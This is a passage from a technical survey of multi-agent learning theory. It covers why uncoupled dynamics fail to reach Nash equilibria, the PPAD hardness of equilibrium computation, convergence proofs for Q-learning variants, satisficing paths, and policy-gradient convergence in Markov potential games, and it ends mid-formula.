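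Extragradient, which converges for xy, also fails in the ring. With a step size of 0.05 and every aᵢ equal to 1, a typical small deviation eventually grows by about 5% a step. A single trial step is not enough to pull player 1 back, because player 1's deviation affects player 3, whose reaction affects player 2, whose reaction affects player 1.

One way around the theorem is to restrict the class of games. If player 1 knows that a two-player game is zero-sum, it can work out player 2's payoffs from its own, and uncoupled methods can converge. They can also converge in two-player potential games, where one shared function records each player's gain from changing strategy. Another way is to aim for a weaker kind of equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled methods can reach correlated equilibria in every finite game. They suggest that some coordination has to come from either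 the learning process or the equilibrium concept.

### Search, memory and anticipation

The 2003 theorem does not cover players who randomise or remember past play. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies players who may randomise and who see one another's actions after every round. If they remember only the latest round, they still cannot be guaranteed to reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. A player who is already best responding must repeat the same action, because the current actions could be the only equilibrium of a game in which that player has the same payoffs. In some games, this prevents the players from ever making the joint move to the equilibrium.

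If a game has a pure equilibrium, remembering the last two rounds is enough for players to reach one. If no player changed action between those two rounds, and a player's own action is a best response to the others', that player repeats it. Otherwise, the player picks an action at random. With probability 1, the players eventually play a pure equilibrium twice in a row, and they keep playing it from then on.

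In the stag hunt, two hunters who start at random and follow this rule need ten rounds on average to play the same pure equilibrium twice in a row. They are equally likely to settle on stag or hare. In larger games, the search can take an extremely long time. If ten players have ten actions each and there is one pure equilibrium, they play it in a random round with probability one in ten billion, and they then have to play it again in the next round.

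Learning mixed equilibria requires a longer memory. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that in every game with bounded payoffs, players who remember a large enough fixed number of recent rounds can make their long-run frequencies of play approach an ε-Nash equilibrium. But this kind of memory cannot guarantee that the probabilities with which they choose actions in each round also converge. If players can retain information for longer, they can record that the search for an equilibrium is over, and then these probabilities converge too.

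These methods search exhaustively rather than improve gradually, and they can fail under even a mild requirement that players adapt sensibly. For example, suppose players may never choose the action that is currently worst for them. In the ring game, each player has only two actions, so this rule forces everyone to best respond, and play never settles at the equilibrium.

Higher-order learning uses memory more systematically, by having players keep extra internal variables such as a forecast of their payoffs. Suppose the players in the ring game follow their gradients in continuous time, but each extrapolates the current trend in its payoffs half a unit of time ahead. Small deviations from the mixed equilibrium then die out, even though no player uses another player's payoff function.

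Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, prove that this approach applies widely. If a finite game has an equilibrium in which every player uses all its actions, and which meets a regularity condition that makes it isolated, then some higher-order uncoupled method converges to it from nearby starting points. The result also extends to players who observe only the payoffs they receive.

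However, no single higher-order method works for every game. Toonsi and Shamma construct pairs of games for which any higher-order method that is locally stable at one game's mixed equilibrium is unstable at the other's. Some mixed equilibria can be learned only by methods whose internal variables are unstable. A designer who knows the game can still choose a suitable method.

### Limits on rules that know the whole game

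Milionis and colleagues prove a limit on learning rules that applies even when a rule can use every player's payoffs. It covers rules that are continuous and deterministic and depend only on the current strategies. Their proof uses the following game, in which player 1 chooses the row.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

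The game has six pure equilibria, which form a loop: (A, A), (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B), (C, A) and back to (A, A). Neighbouring equilibria differ in one player's action, and if that player mixes the two actions, the result is also an equilibrium. The set of all equilibria is therefore a closed path with six sides.

Milionis and colleagues use a demanding definition of convergence. They suppose that an adversary can nudge the players' strategies by arbitrarily small amounts as they move. A rule counts as convergent only if the Nash equilibria are exactly the points to which the adversary could make play return. This excludes rules under which play cycles and rules under which small nudges can move play from one equilibrium on the loop to another but never back.

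A convergent rule would have to draw every starting point into the loop. This is impossible because the space of all strategy pairs has no holes, while the loop has one. It would be like shrinking a disc onto its rim without tearing it. So some starting points never lead to the loop.

The problem remains if we accept approximate equilibria, because these still form a region with a hole in it. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the result holds for ε up to about 0.09. It also holds for all games close enough to this one, provided ε is large compared with the difference in payoffs between the two games.

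The game with the loop is degenerate: it has ties between payoffs that almost any small change would break. For exact equilibria, the impossibility result does not hold in non-degenerate games, because one can pick an equilibrium and have the players move straight towards it from wherever they are. This rule converges, but it is not much use as a learning method because somebody must find the equilibrium before learning begins.

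*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) examines whether each step of a convergent rule can be easy to compute. The paper calls a rule locally tractable if, for any game and any current strategies, the next step can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game. Such a rule may still take an enormous number of steps to converge.

The straight-line rule isn't locally tractable unless equilibria are easy to find in general. Its move at any point gives the direction of the equilibrium, which defines a line containing it. Biggar and colleagues show how to find all the equilibria on a given line in polynomial time. If the rule's move could be computed efficiently, a single move would therefore be enough to find an equilibrium in polynomial time.

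They also construct a more elaborate family of rules, which divide the space of strategies into regions and steer play towards a different equilibrium in each. Under such a rule, the direction of movement from a random point almost never points straight at an equilibrium unless the game has only one equilibrium. Checking one move would therefore almost certainly show whether the equilibrium is unique. Deciding this is NP-hard, so if such a rule were tractable, fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, which most researchers think is false.

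Another theorem covers any convergent rule that has a measure of progress, a quantity that improves at every step until play reaches an equilibrium. If both the rule and the measure were easy to compute, finding a Nash equilibrium would reduce to a search by steady local improvement. Two complexity classes that researchers widely believe to be different would then be equal.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same obstacle applies to every locally tractable rule, meaning that if any such rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, then finding equilibria must be easy in general. This is difficult to prove because the rule could take exponentially many steps, so running it would not give a fast algorithm. They also show that a common style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and queries its move at various points, cannot succeed. An adversary can answer the queries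 with tiny, easily computed moves and afterwards complete them into a rule that does converge.

The three results rule out different things. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem concerns what players know about one another, and Milionis and colleagues' concerns the shape of the set of equilibria. If the new conjecture is true, even a training procedure with full knowledge of a non-degenerate game could not guarantee convergence using steps of this kind that take little computation. Biggar and colleagues suggest taking a standard rule and computing where it leads from each starting point, instead of looking for a rule that reaches Nash equilibria.

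### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Memory and randomness help with some of these limits, but they do not make equilibria easy to find. The relevant complexity class, PPAD, contains search problems that always have a solution. In a typical one, a short program gives the points before and after any point in a huge network of separate paths. Given one end of one path, the task is to find its other end, which must exist, or an end of any other path. Following the path from the known end always works, but the path may have exponentially many points.

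A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two-player games. Hansen and Nie recount that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium in games with more players is also PPAD-complete when ε shrinks polynomially as the game grows.

A learning method that reached an equilibrium of every two-player game in polynomially many steps, each quick to compute, would be a fast algorithm for finding equilibria in these games. Unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm, every learning method must therefore be slow or fail on some games, whether or not it uses memory or knows every player's payoffs. The same holds for randomised methods unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD. These limits concern the worst case. Linear programming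 solves two-player zero-sum games efficiently, and a designer who chooses the game can choose one that is easy to solve.

Finding a stationary equilibrium of a stochastic game is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, because a one-shot game is a stochastic game with one state. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) proves that the discounted problem is still in PPAD, and that it remains PPAD-hard even when players take turns, so that at most one player has a choice in each state. Turn-based games can be solved in polynomial time under additional conditions on the rewards.

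*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows that the problem remains hard with two players and a fixed level of accuracy. Hansen and Nie show that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, finding a stationary ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game is PPAD-hard for any ε below about 0.0006.

In one-shot games, coarse correlated equilibria avoid this problem, since linear programming finds them exactly and no-regret learning approaches them. In stochastic games, they do not help if the policies must be stationary. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even in two-player turn-based games with a fixed discount factor and fixed accuracy. Their result applies to equilibria in which no player can gain much by deviating, whichever state the game starts in. If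 this only has to hold on average over starting states, the proof for fixed accuracy relies on a further conjecture about PPAD.

The proof uses turn-based games, where players with stationary policies cannot correlate their actions. Only one player acts in each state, and a stationary policy cannot carry a random signal from one state to another. A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium therefore gives a Nash equilibrium, so it is at least as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium, which is known to be hard.

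This left open whether the problem was hard only because of that collapse. In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) show that it is hard even without the collapse. They study two-player games in which both players affect the rewards but only one controls how the state changes. Coarse correlated equilibria do not generally collapse to Nash equilibria in these games, yet finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-complete, even when each player has only two actions.

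The difficulty depends on what the players may remember. Suppose the players in such a game receive a shared random signal before play starts, and each uses it to choose a stationary policy for the whole game. No-regret learning then finds a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently. The signal correlates the players' actions across states, which a single stationary rule for drawing joint actions cannot do.

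The problem is easy for all finite discounted games if policies can depend on the number of steps played. If γ is 0.9, the steps after the first 46 have less than 1% of the total weight, so ignoring them changes the payoffs little. The last of the 46 steps is then a one-shot game in each state, and linear programming finds a coarse correlated equilibrium for it. The resulting values determine the payoffs one step earlier, and the calculation continues back to the start, with each step depending only on later steps that are already solved. With stationary policies there is no last step to start from, because the policy being computed also determines the future values.

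The same calculation with Nash equilibria would require solving a PPAD-hard problem at each step.

Working backwards requires knowing the game's rewards and transitions. Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm for players who have to discover these by playing. It learns a coarse correlated equilibrium in policies that depend on the state and the step, using polynomial computing time and a polynomial number of games. Earlier algorithms for such policies needed a number of games that grew exponentially with the number of players.

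Another method, V-learning, produces policies that depend on the history of play. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the experience V-learning needs grows with the largest number of actions any one player has, rather than with the number of joint actions. For ten players with ten actions each, the first number is ten and the second is ten billion.

Players need shared randomness to use either kind of policy, so the agents would need a common random signal after training as well as during it. They would also have to keep following the signal, although an agent in a coarse correlated equilibrium may gain by deviating once it has seen its assigned action, as in the rock-paper-scissors example.

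## Convergence proofs for Q-learning methods

These hardness results leave room for methods that converge in narrower classes of games. The oldest such methods build on Q-learning, with which a single agent can find an optimal policy without knowing the rewards or transition probabilities. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action a in state s. After each step it receives a reward r, sees the next state s′, and moves the estimate towards a new target:

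Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ].

The step size α is between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the next action a′.

Ozdaglar and colleagues outline a convergence proof by Tsitsiklis, which uses the same contraction as Fink's proof. If every estimate is within D of its true value, the expected target is within γD of the true value. Random transitions add noise, but it averages out if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/k on the kth visit. The errors eventually stay below any bound slightly above γD, and repeating the argument shows that they converge to zero. The proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

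The convergence proof for single-agent Q-learning works because a maximum never changes by more than the largest change in the numbers it compares. In a game, the next state's value also depends on what other players do, so the proof must replace the maximum with another operator that has the same property.

### Minimax-Q

In a stochastic game, each player's Q-value depends on the joint action, so the Q-values in one state form the payoff table of a one-shot game, called the stage game. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium of a stage game gives player 1 the same payoff, the minimax value, which is the most that player 1 can guarantee.

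Shapley used this minimax value as the replacement. If no payoff in a stage game changes by more than d, player 1 can keep its old strategy and still guarantee the old value minus d. Player 2 can also keep its old strategy and hold player 1 to the old value plus d, so the minimax value changes by at most d. Future values are discounted by γ, so each update of all the states shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 falls below 0.1 after 44 updates.

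Littman's minimax-Q algorithm (1994) replaces the maximum in Q-learning with the minimax value, which it computes by linear programming at each step. The Q-values converge with probability 1 if the players try every joint action infinitely often in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably. Each player must see its opponent's actions and know that the game is zero-sum. A player can then derive a policy from the final Q-values by playing a minimax strategy in each stage game.

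In general-sum games, a stage game's equilibria can have different values, such as 4 and 3 in the stag hunt. A fixed rule for choosing among equilibria, such as taking the one with the highest total payoff, makes the update single-valued but doesn't make it a contraction. Suppose player 1 alone chooses between A, with payoffs (1, 0), and B, with payoffs (0.99, 3). The only equilibrium is A, so player 2's value is 0. If player 1's payoff from B rises by 0.02, the only equilibrium is B, and player 2's value jumps to 3. No selection rule can prevent this, because each version of the game has only one equilibrium. A small error in player 1's estimates can therefore cause a large error in player 2's.

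### Nash-Q

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extend the method by using a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Each learner keeps a table of Q-values for every player, including itself, and repeats three steps:

1. It acts, then observes everybody's actions and rewards and the next state s′.
2. It computes a Nash equilibrium of the stage game that its current tables give for s′.
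3. It updates each player i's table for the joint action a that the players just took in state s:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a) + α[ rᵢ + γ Nashᵢ(s′) ],

where Nashᵢ(s′) is player i's payoff in the equilibrium from step 2. Computing that equilibrium is itself PPAD-hard in general.

The convergence proof requires the usual conditions on visits and step sizes, plus a strong condition on the stage games. Either all the stage games that arise during learning must have a global optimum, or all of them must have a saddle point, and the learners must always use that kind of equilibrium. A global optimum is a joint action that gives every player its highest payoff in the stage game. A saddle point is an equilibrium at which no player is worse off if the others deviate.

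Both conditions restore the property that Shapley's proof uses. At a global optimum, a player's value is the largest payoff in its table, which can't change by more than the largest change in any entry. At a saddle point, a player who keeps its strategy gets at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the others do. Its value is then again the most it can guarantee, so Shapley's argument applies to each player separately.

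The stag hunt shows why learners must not switch between global optima and saddle points. Hunting stag together is a global optimum worth 4, while hunting hare together is a saddle point worth 3, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does. Learners who switched between them would have no fixed value to converge to.

Nash-Q can converge to a bad outcome even when the condition is satisfied. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it can converge to mutual defection, which has the lowest total payoff in the table. Mutual defection is a saddle point because a defector does better if the other player switches to cooperating.

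Many ordinary games have neither kind of equilibrium. Suppose two friends each choose one of two cafés. They get 2 and 1 if they meet at the first, 1 and 2 if they meet at the second, and nothing if they miss each other. No outcome is best for both, and at every equilibrium one friend's deviation can lower the other's payoff.

The condition must also hold for the estimated Q-values throughout learning, so it can fail even if every stage game built from the correct Q-values satisfies it. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call it "extremely unlikely" that a game will meet this requirement, and add that whether a game meets it is hard to check in advance. They found few natural examples beyond zero-sum games and games with shared rewards. Even with the correct Q-values, players facing several optimal equilibria would need a way to choose the same one.

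The condition is sufficient for convergence but doesn't seem to be necessary. Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q in two grid games, both of which produced stage games that violated it. Learning always converged in the first game, which has a single set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three.

### Cyclic equilibria

Learning the right Q-values may not be enough to find an equilibrium policy. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman prove this in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* with games like the earlier one, in which each player controls one state and either keeps play there or sends it to the other player's state. The Q-values at the earlier game's only stationary equilibrium are as follows.

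| Action | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 4 | 4 |
| Player 1 sends | 4 | 6 |
| Player 2 keeps | 7 | 4 |
| Player 2 sends | 3 | 4 |

The player in control is indifferent between its two actions, so any mixture of them is a best response according to the table. The correct probability is the one that keeps the other player indifferent in the other state, and the table doesn't contain that probability.

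Adding 1/4 to a player's reward on every step that leads to the other player's state produces a second game with exactly the same Q-values but a different equilibrium. In the new game's only stationary equilibrium, both players send with probability 1/2, whereas in the original game player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. So no procedure that uses only the Q-values can find the equilibrium of both games. Zinkevich and colleagues note that also storing the value of each state might avoid the problem. It does in this example, since player 1's value in state 2 is 16/3 in the original game and 5 in the new one.

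Value iteration, the version of these updates for a known game, doesn't even reach the right Q-values here. If all the values start at 0, the policies it computes repeat in a cycle of five. When these policies are played in the reverse of the order they were computed, both players keep for two steps, then only player 2 sends, then both send, then only player 1 sends. A player's action takes effect only if play is in that player's state.

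Such a cycle can itself be an equilibrium. In a cyclic equilibrium, the players repeat a fixed sequence of stationary policies, and no player can gain by deviating at any point. Here player 1's value in state 1 varies between about 5.2 and 6.8 over the cycle, compared with 4 in the stationary equilibrium. Player 2's value in state 2 also stays above its stationary equilibrium value of 4. The players need a shared clock to know which policy comes next.

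Simpler update rules do converge in this game, but to policies that are not equilibria. Littman's Friend-Q assumes the other player will act in the learner's interest, so both players send. Player 1 then earns nothing and would do better to keep. His Foe-Q assumes the other player will do the learner as much harm as possible, so both players keep. Player 1 then gets 4 in state 1, when it could get 9 by sending.

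Zinkevich and colleagues also tested value iteration on random games with deterministic transitions. When players took turns, it converged to a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99% of games, counting a single stationary policy as a cycle of one. In 26% of simultaneous-move games with ten states and three actions per player, none of eight ways of choosing stage-game values led to a stationary equilibrium. The rule that picks the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff still converged to a cyclic correlated equilibrium about 99% of the time.

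### Learning at different speeds

Nash-Q requires each learner to track every player's rewards, whereas a decentralised learner uses only its own and often doesn't see the others' actions. The simplest approach is for each player to run ordinary Q-learning as if it were alone. The single-agent proof then fails because the values each learner is trying to estimate change as the other players' policies change. According to *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics*, such learners can behave chaotically in some games while earning more on average than at any Nash equilibrium.

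Two-timescale learning makes the problem more stable by having players adapt their behaviour quickly and their estimates of the future slowly. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a version that Sayin and colleagues published in 2021. For each state, each player quickly updates its estimates of the values of its own actions and slowly updates its estimate of the state's value. Players choose actions by a smoothed best response, which favours actions with higher estimates but gives every action some probability. A temperature parameter controls how much they randomise.

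The fast step size might shrink as 1/k^0.6 over k visits to a state, and the slow one as 1/k. After 10,000 visits, the fast steps are about 40 times as large as the slow ones. While the players adapt to one another, the estimated value of the next state hardly changes, so each state looks like a fixed one-shot game played repeatedly. An earlier theorem shows that this kind of learning converges in fixed zero-sum games. The slow estimates therefore eventually follow Shapley's update, which is a contraction.

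One difficulty is that each player estimates the future separately, so their estimated payoffs may not sum to zero even if the real ones do. Suppose these sums are at most d away from zero. Apart from the effect of smoothing, the sums of the players' state values eventually come within λd of zero, for some λ slightly above 1. Discounting by a factor γ then brings the payoff sums within γλd of zero. If λ is below 1/γ, this bound is smaller than d, so repeating the argument shrinks the mismatch to zero, again apart from the effect of smoothing.

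The theorem requires that the game be two-player and zero-sum, that both players use this method, and that every state recur infinitely often. The players need not know that the game is zero-sum, or even that they have an opponent. Because of the smoothing, the theorem guarantees only approximate values, and a near-equilibrium in a weighted average of the players' recent strategies. With γ = 0.9 and two actions per player, the bound on the error in the values is at least 290 times the temperature. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, so that no total exceeds 10, guaranteeing an error below 1 requires a temperature of about 0.003.

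In general-sum games, both parts of the argument can fail. Players may cycle in a fixed stage game, as in Shapley's three-action game, and the update for the slowly updated value estimates may not be a contraction.

A different argument covers games in which all players receive the same reward. In *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026) have each player update three things at different speeds. Its estimates of its own actions' values change fastest, its policy more slowly, and its estimates of the states' values slowest. The policy moves in small steps towards the action with the highest current estimate, with a fixed rate of random exploration.

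Shared rewards do not make the update a contraction, because different equilibria can have different values, such as 10 and 1 in the earlier coordination game. But when one player moves towards a best response, every player's reward rises. Noise and simultaneous moves can temporarily lower the estimated values, but Donmez and colleagues show that the total effect of these decreases vanishes over time. The estimates are bounded and almost never fall, so they converge. The limit is an approximate equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is the one with value 10.

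Their proofs for both zero-sum and shared-reward games assume that any state can follow any other, whatever the players do. The game in which killing a stag empties the forest would violate this even if the hunters shared their catch, because the forest can't become bare while both hunt hare. Exploration also limits accuracy. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and exploration 1% of the time, the bound on what a player could still gain by deviating is 2.

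For shared rewards, the proof also restricts the step sizes so much that the speeds separate very slowly. The policy's steps must shrink faster than 1/k^0.9, while the slow values' steps shrink as 1/k. After a million steps, the policy's steps are still less than four times as large as the slow values' steps. The theorem covers only the limit and gives no estimate of how long convergence takes.

### Exploration phases

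Another approach is to keep every player's policy fixed for long phases of learning. In a 2017 method by Arslan and Yüksel, which Ozdaglar and colleagues also review, each player follows a deterministic policy with occasional random actions and runs ordinary Q-learning. Because no policy changes during a phase, each player faces a stationary problem and the single-agent proof applies. At the end of the phase, a player keeps its policy if that policy is close enough to a best response. Otherwise, the player switches to a best response with some probability.

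The chance of not switching prevents agents from swapping actions forever. Two hunters who start with different actions and always best respond would do this, because both switch in every phase. If each instead switches with probability 1/2, there is an even chance in each phase that exactly one switches, which puts them at an equilibrium. They reach one in two phases on average, and are equally likely to end up both hunting stag or both hunting hare.

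The proof requires the game to be weakly acyclic, meaning that from any set of deterministic policies, some sequence of best-response switches by one player at a time leads to an equilibrium. There are finitely many such policies, and in every phase the players have some chance of making the next switch in the sequence, so they eventually reach an equilibrium. Games with shared rewards qualify because each strict improvement raises the common payoff. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic because it has no equilibrium in deterministic policies. The players must also start and end their phases together, and the phases must be long enough for accurate estimates.

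This method may settle on a poor equilibrium. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* presents a later algorithm that reaches the best joint policies in common-interest games (such as the stag hunt), where every player strictly prefers those policies to all others.

### Satisficing paths

The requirement of weak acyclicity comes from allowing only best-response switches. In *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues study a looser rule under which players who are best responding must keep their current strategy, while any other player may switch to any strategy. They call a sequence of strategies that obeys this rule a satisficing path. They prove that in every finite one-shot game with n players, a satisficing path of at most n steps leads from any starting point to a Nash equilibrium.

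The proof first makes as many players as possible dissatisfied, meaning that they are no longer best responding. In matching pennies, suppose both players show heads. Player 1, who wants to match, is satisfied, and player 2 is not. Player 2 then switches to showing tails with probability 0.6, rather than to its best response of always showing tails, which would start the usual cycle. Player 2 could still do better by always showing tails, and player 1 would now prefer tails, so both are dissatisfied. Both are therefore free to move, and they jump to the equilibrium.

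In larger games, the players may reach a point where some are satisfied and no permitted switch can make a satisfied player dissatisfied without satisfying somebody else. The dissatisfied players then move to an equilibrium of the game among themselves, with the satisfied players' strategies fixed. A continuity argument shows that the satisfied players are still best responding, so the players have reached an equilibrium of the full game.

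Yongacoglu and colleagues stress that this is an existence proof and not a learning algorithm, because the last jump requires somebody to know an equilibrium. A learning method can use the result by having dissatisfied players choose new strategies at random until they take the right path by luck, but this could take a long time. If each player in matching pennies picks a probability at random from 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, the chance that both pick 50% is about one in ten thousand.

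Such a method also needs a path that uses only strategies available to the players. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) gives a three-player game with exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies. If exactly two players are best responding at the start and nobody may randomise, no satisficing path reaches it. Learners with noisy estimates must also count a player as satisfied when it is within some ε of a best response, so more players keep their strategies fixed. Whether the theorem still holds for small ε is an open question.

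For stochastic games, satisficing paths to equilibrium always exist with two players, and with any number of players if the game is symmetric. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) describes the general case with three or more players as open. Its proof for one-shot games finds the path using the fact that a player's expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. In a stochastic game, changing a policy in one state also changes how often play visits the other states, so the payoff is no longer linear. The paper attributes the missing result to this proof technique and says the theorem is likely to extend to stochastic games.

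All the convergence proofs in this section also assume that learners store a separate estimate for every state-action pair, which is impossible in most environments where people train neural networks. A network shares parameters across states, so an update that corrects one estimate can make others less accurate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside this tabular setting, even with a single learner.

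## Convergence proofs for policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods adjust a player's policy directly, in the direction that increases its expected reward fastest, instead of deriving the policy from a table of Q-values. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses methods of this kind. In independent policy gradient, all the players adjust their policies at the same time, each using only its own rewards:

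πᵢ ← Proj[ πᵢ + η ∇ᵢVᵢ(π) ].

Here ∇ᵢVᵢ(π) is the gradient of player i's value with respect to its own action probabilities, η is the step size, and Proj replaces the result with the nearest valid set of probabilities. Most of the theory assumes that a player stores a separate probability for each action in each state.

In the zero-sum game with payoff xy, players who each follow the gradient of their own payoff spiral away from the only equilibrium. A convergence proof therefore has to assume something about the game or the starting point that prevents such spirals.

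### Games with a shared potential

In a Markov potential game, a single function Φ of all the players' policies records what any player gains by changing policy alone. For every player i, every starting state and any two policies πᵢ and πᵢ′,

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

where π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. If all the players receive the same reward, Φ is simply their common value. Their payoffs may also differ, as in the one-day stag hunt. If the hunters hunt stag with probabilities p and q, the potential is

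Φ = pq + 3(1 − p)(1 − q).

Hunter 1's payoff and Φ both change with p at a rate of 4q − 3, and hunter 2's payoff and Φ both change with q at a rate of 4p − 3.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, prove that independent policy gradient reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in every finite Markov potential game. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) gives a similar proof. The argument first shows that the players' simultaneous updates increase the potential function Φ, and then that this increase can stop only near an equilibrium.

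By the definition of Φ, each player's gradient equals the corresponding part of the gradient of Φ. Players who each climb their own value therefore jointly climb Φ, even without knowing it. If the step size is small enough, every step raises Φ by at least a fixed multiple of the step's squared length. Since Φ is bounded, the players can't keep taking long steps, so they eventually take a very short one.

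A short step means that the gradients predict almost no gain from any change of policy. In many optimisation problems, this also happens at poor local optima. Gradient domination rules that out for each player separately. While the other players' policies stay fixed, player i faces a single-agent problem, and

player i's largest possible gain ≤ C × the largest gain that its gradient predicts.

The coverage factor C is the largest ratio, across states, of how often play visits a state under player i's best response to how often it does under the current policies. If C is finite and no small change along the gradient improves player i's return, then player i cannot gain from any change to its policy, however large. When this holds for every player, the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

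The earlier game in which one player puts down two coins shows why coverage matters. The player earns 3 for two heads, 1 for two tails and nothing for a mixed pair. Suppose it now has separate probabilities of showing heads on the first coin, on the second coin after a head, and on the second coin after a tail. If the player always shows tails, following the gradient still brings no improvement, because the player never shows a head first and so never learns what to do after one.

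Now suppose 1% of plays start with a head already on the table. The gain predicted from the gradient for showing heads in that state is then 0.03. The best policy would reach the state 100 times as often as the current one, so C is 100 and the largest possible gain is at most 100 × 0.03 = 3. It is actually about 2. With a step size of 0.1, the player needs more than 110 steps before it starts to prefer heads for the first coin. If only 0.01% of plays started with a head, it would need more than 11,000.

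### Rates

With exact gradients, Leonardos and colleagues show that an ε-Nash equilibrium appears within

T = 16nγD²SAΦₘₐₓ / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²)

steps, for n players, S states, at most A actions per player, rewards between −1 and 1, and a potential of at most Φₘₐₓ. D measures how much more often some policy visits a state than play starts there. The bound is very cautious. For two players with two actions each, two states, γ = 0.9 and Φₘₐₓ = 1, it takes more than a billion steps to guarantee ε = 0.1, even with D at its minimum of 1.

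In practice, players must estimate their gradients from play. The bound on the number of steps then grows with D⁴/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64 instead of 4. The estimate divides by the probabilities of the actions taken, so a rarely chosen action occasionally produces an enormous estimate. To limit this noise, the proof requires every player to act at random some of the time.

These bounds guarantee that at least one of the first T sets of policies is an ε-equilibrium, but not that the last one is. *Gradient play in stochastic games* also shows that, with exact gradients, the players' possible gains from changing policy alone go to zero in the limit. Its bound on the number of steps grows with the sum of the players' action counts, whereas the bound for a central learner choosing joint actions would grow with their product. However, the central learner would find the best joint policy,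 while independent players find only an equilibrium.

The equilibrium that policy-gradient methods find depends on where they start. In a Markov potential game, strict equilibria are local maxima of the potential function Φ, while equilibria in which every player uses every action are saddle points, from which Φ increases in some directions. In a stag hunt where the players initially hunt stag with probabilities p and q, small gradient steps lead both to hunt stag if p + q is above 1.5 and both to hunt hare if it is below. The global maximum of Φ isn't necessarily the best outcome for the players. Here Φ is 3 when both hunt hare and 1 when both hunt stag, although both do better hunting stag.

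Leonardos and colleagues also tested the method on eight agents who choose among four places and prefer crowded ones. If more than four agents gather in one place, everybody's reward drops until the agents spread out to two per place. In all ten runs, the agents learned to split evenly between the two best places, and across all four after a drop. The step size was about 6,000 times as large as the proof allows. With a step size ten times larger than that, the agents didn't converge consistently.

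### Why a potential in every state is not enough

A game can have a potential in each state without being a Markov potential game. In an example by Leonardos and colleagues, player A receives a reward of 2 per step in one state and player B receives 2 per step in the other, whatever actions they choose. Play stays in the current state if their actions match and moves to the other state if they differ.

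Actions don't affect the immediate rewards, so each state on its own has a potential. But in A's state, A wants to match and B wants to differ, which makes the whole game a version of matching pennies. The game therefore has no equilibrium in deterministic policies, so it can't be a Markov potential game, since every such game has one at the maximum of Φ.

Besides conflict, another obstacle can arise when players' policies affect how long a game lasts. Suppose two friends play a coordination game like the one with the two cafés, and the game continues only while both choose the first café. The game's duration then multiplies payoffs that differ between the friends. No single function matches both friends' gains exactly, but one function rises whenever either friend gains by changing policy alone. Leonardos and colleagues argue that policy gradient still converges in such games, but they can't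 give a rate.

If every state has a potential, the whole game has one too when the players' actions don't affect the transitions or when all the players receive the same rewards. The whole game can also have a potential when some states don't. For example, if two players play matching pennies and each then receives the other's winnings, adjusted for discounting, their total rewards are equal, so the whole game can have a potential even though matching pennies doesn't.

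### Equilibria that attract nearby players

Without a potential, some equilibria still attract players who start close to them. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, study general stochastic games that have some chance of ending at every step. Let v(π) list all the players' gradients. An equilibrium π* is stable if

⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ < 0

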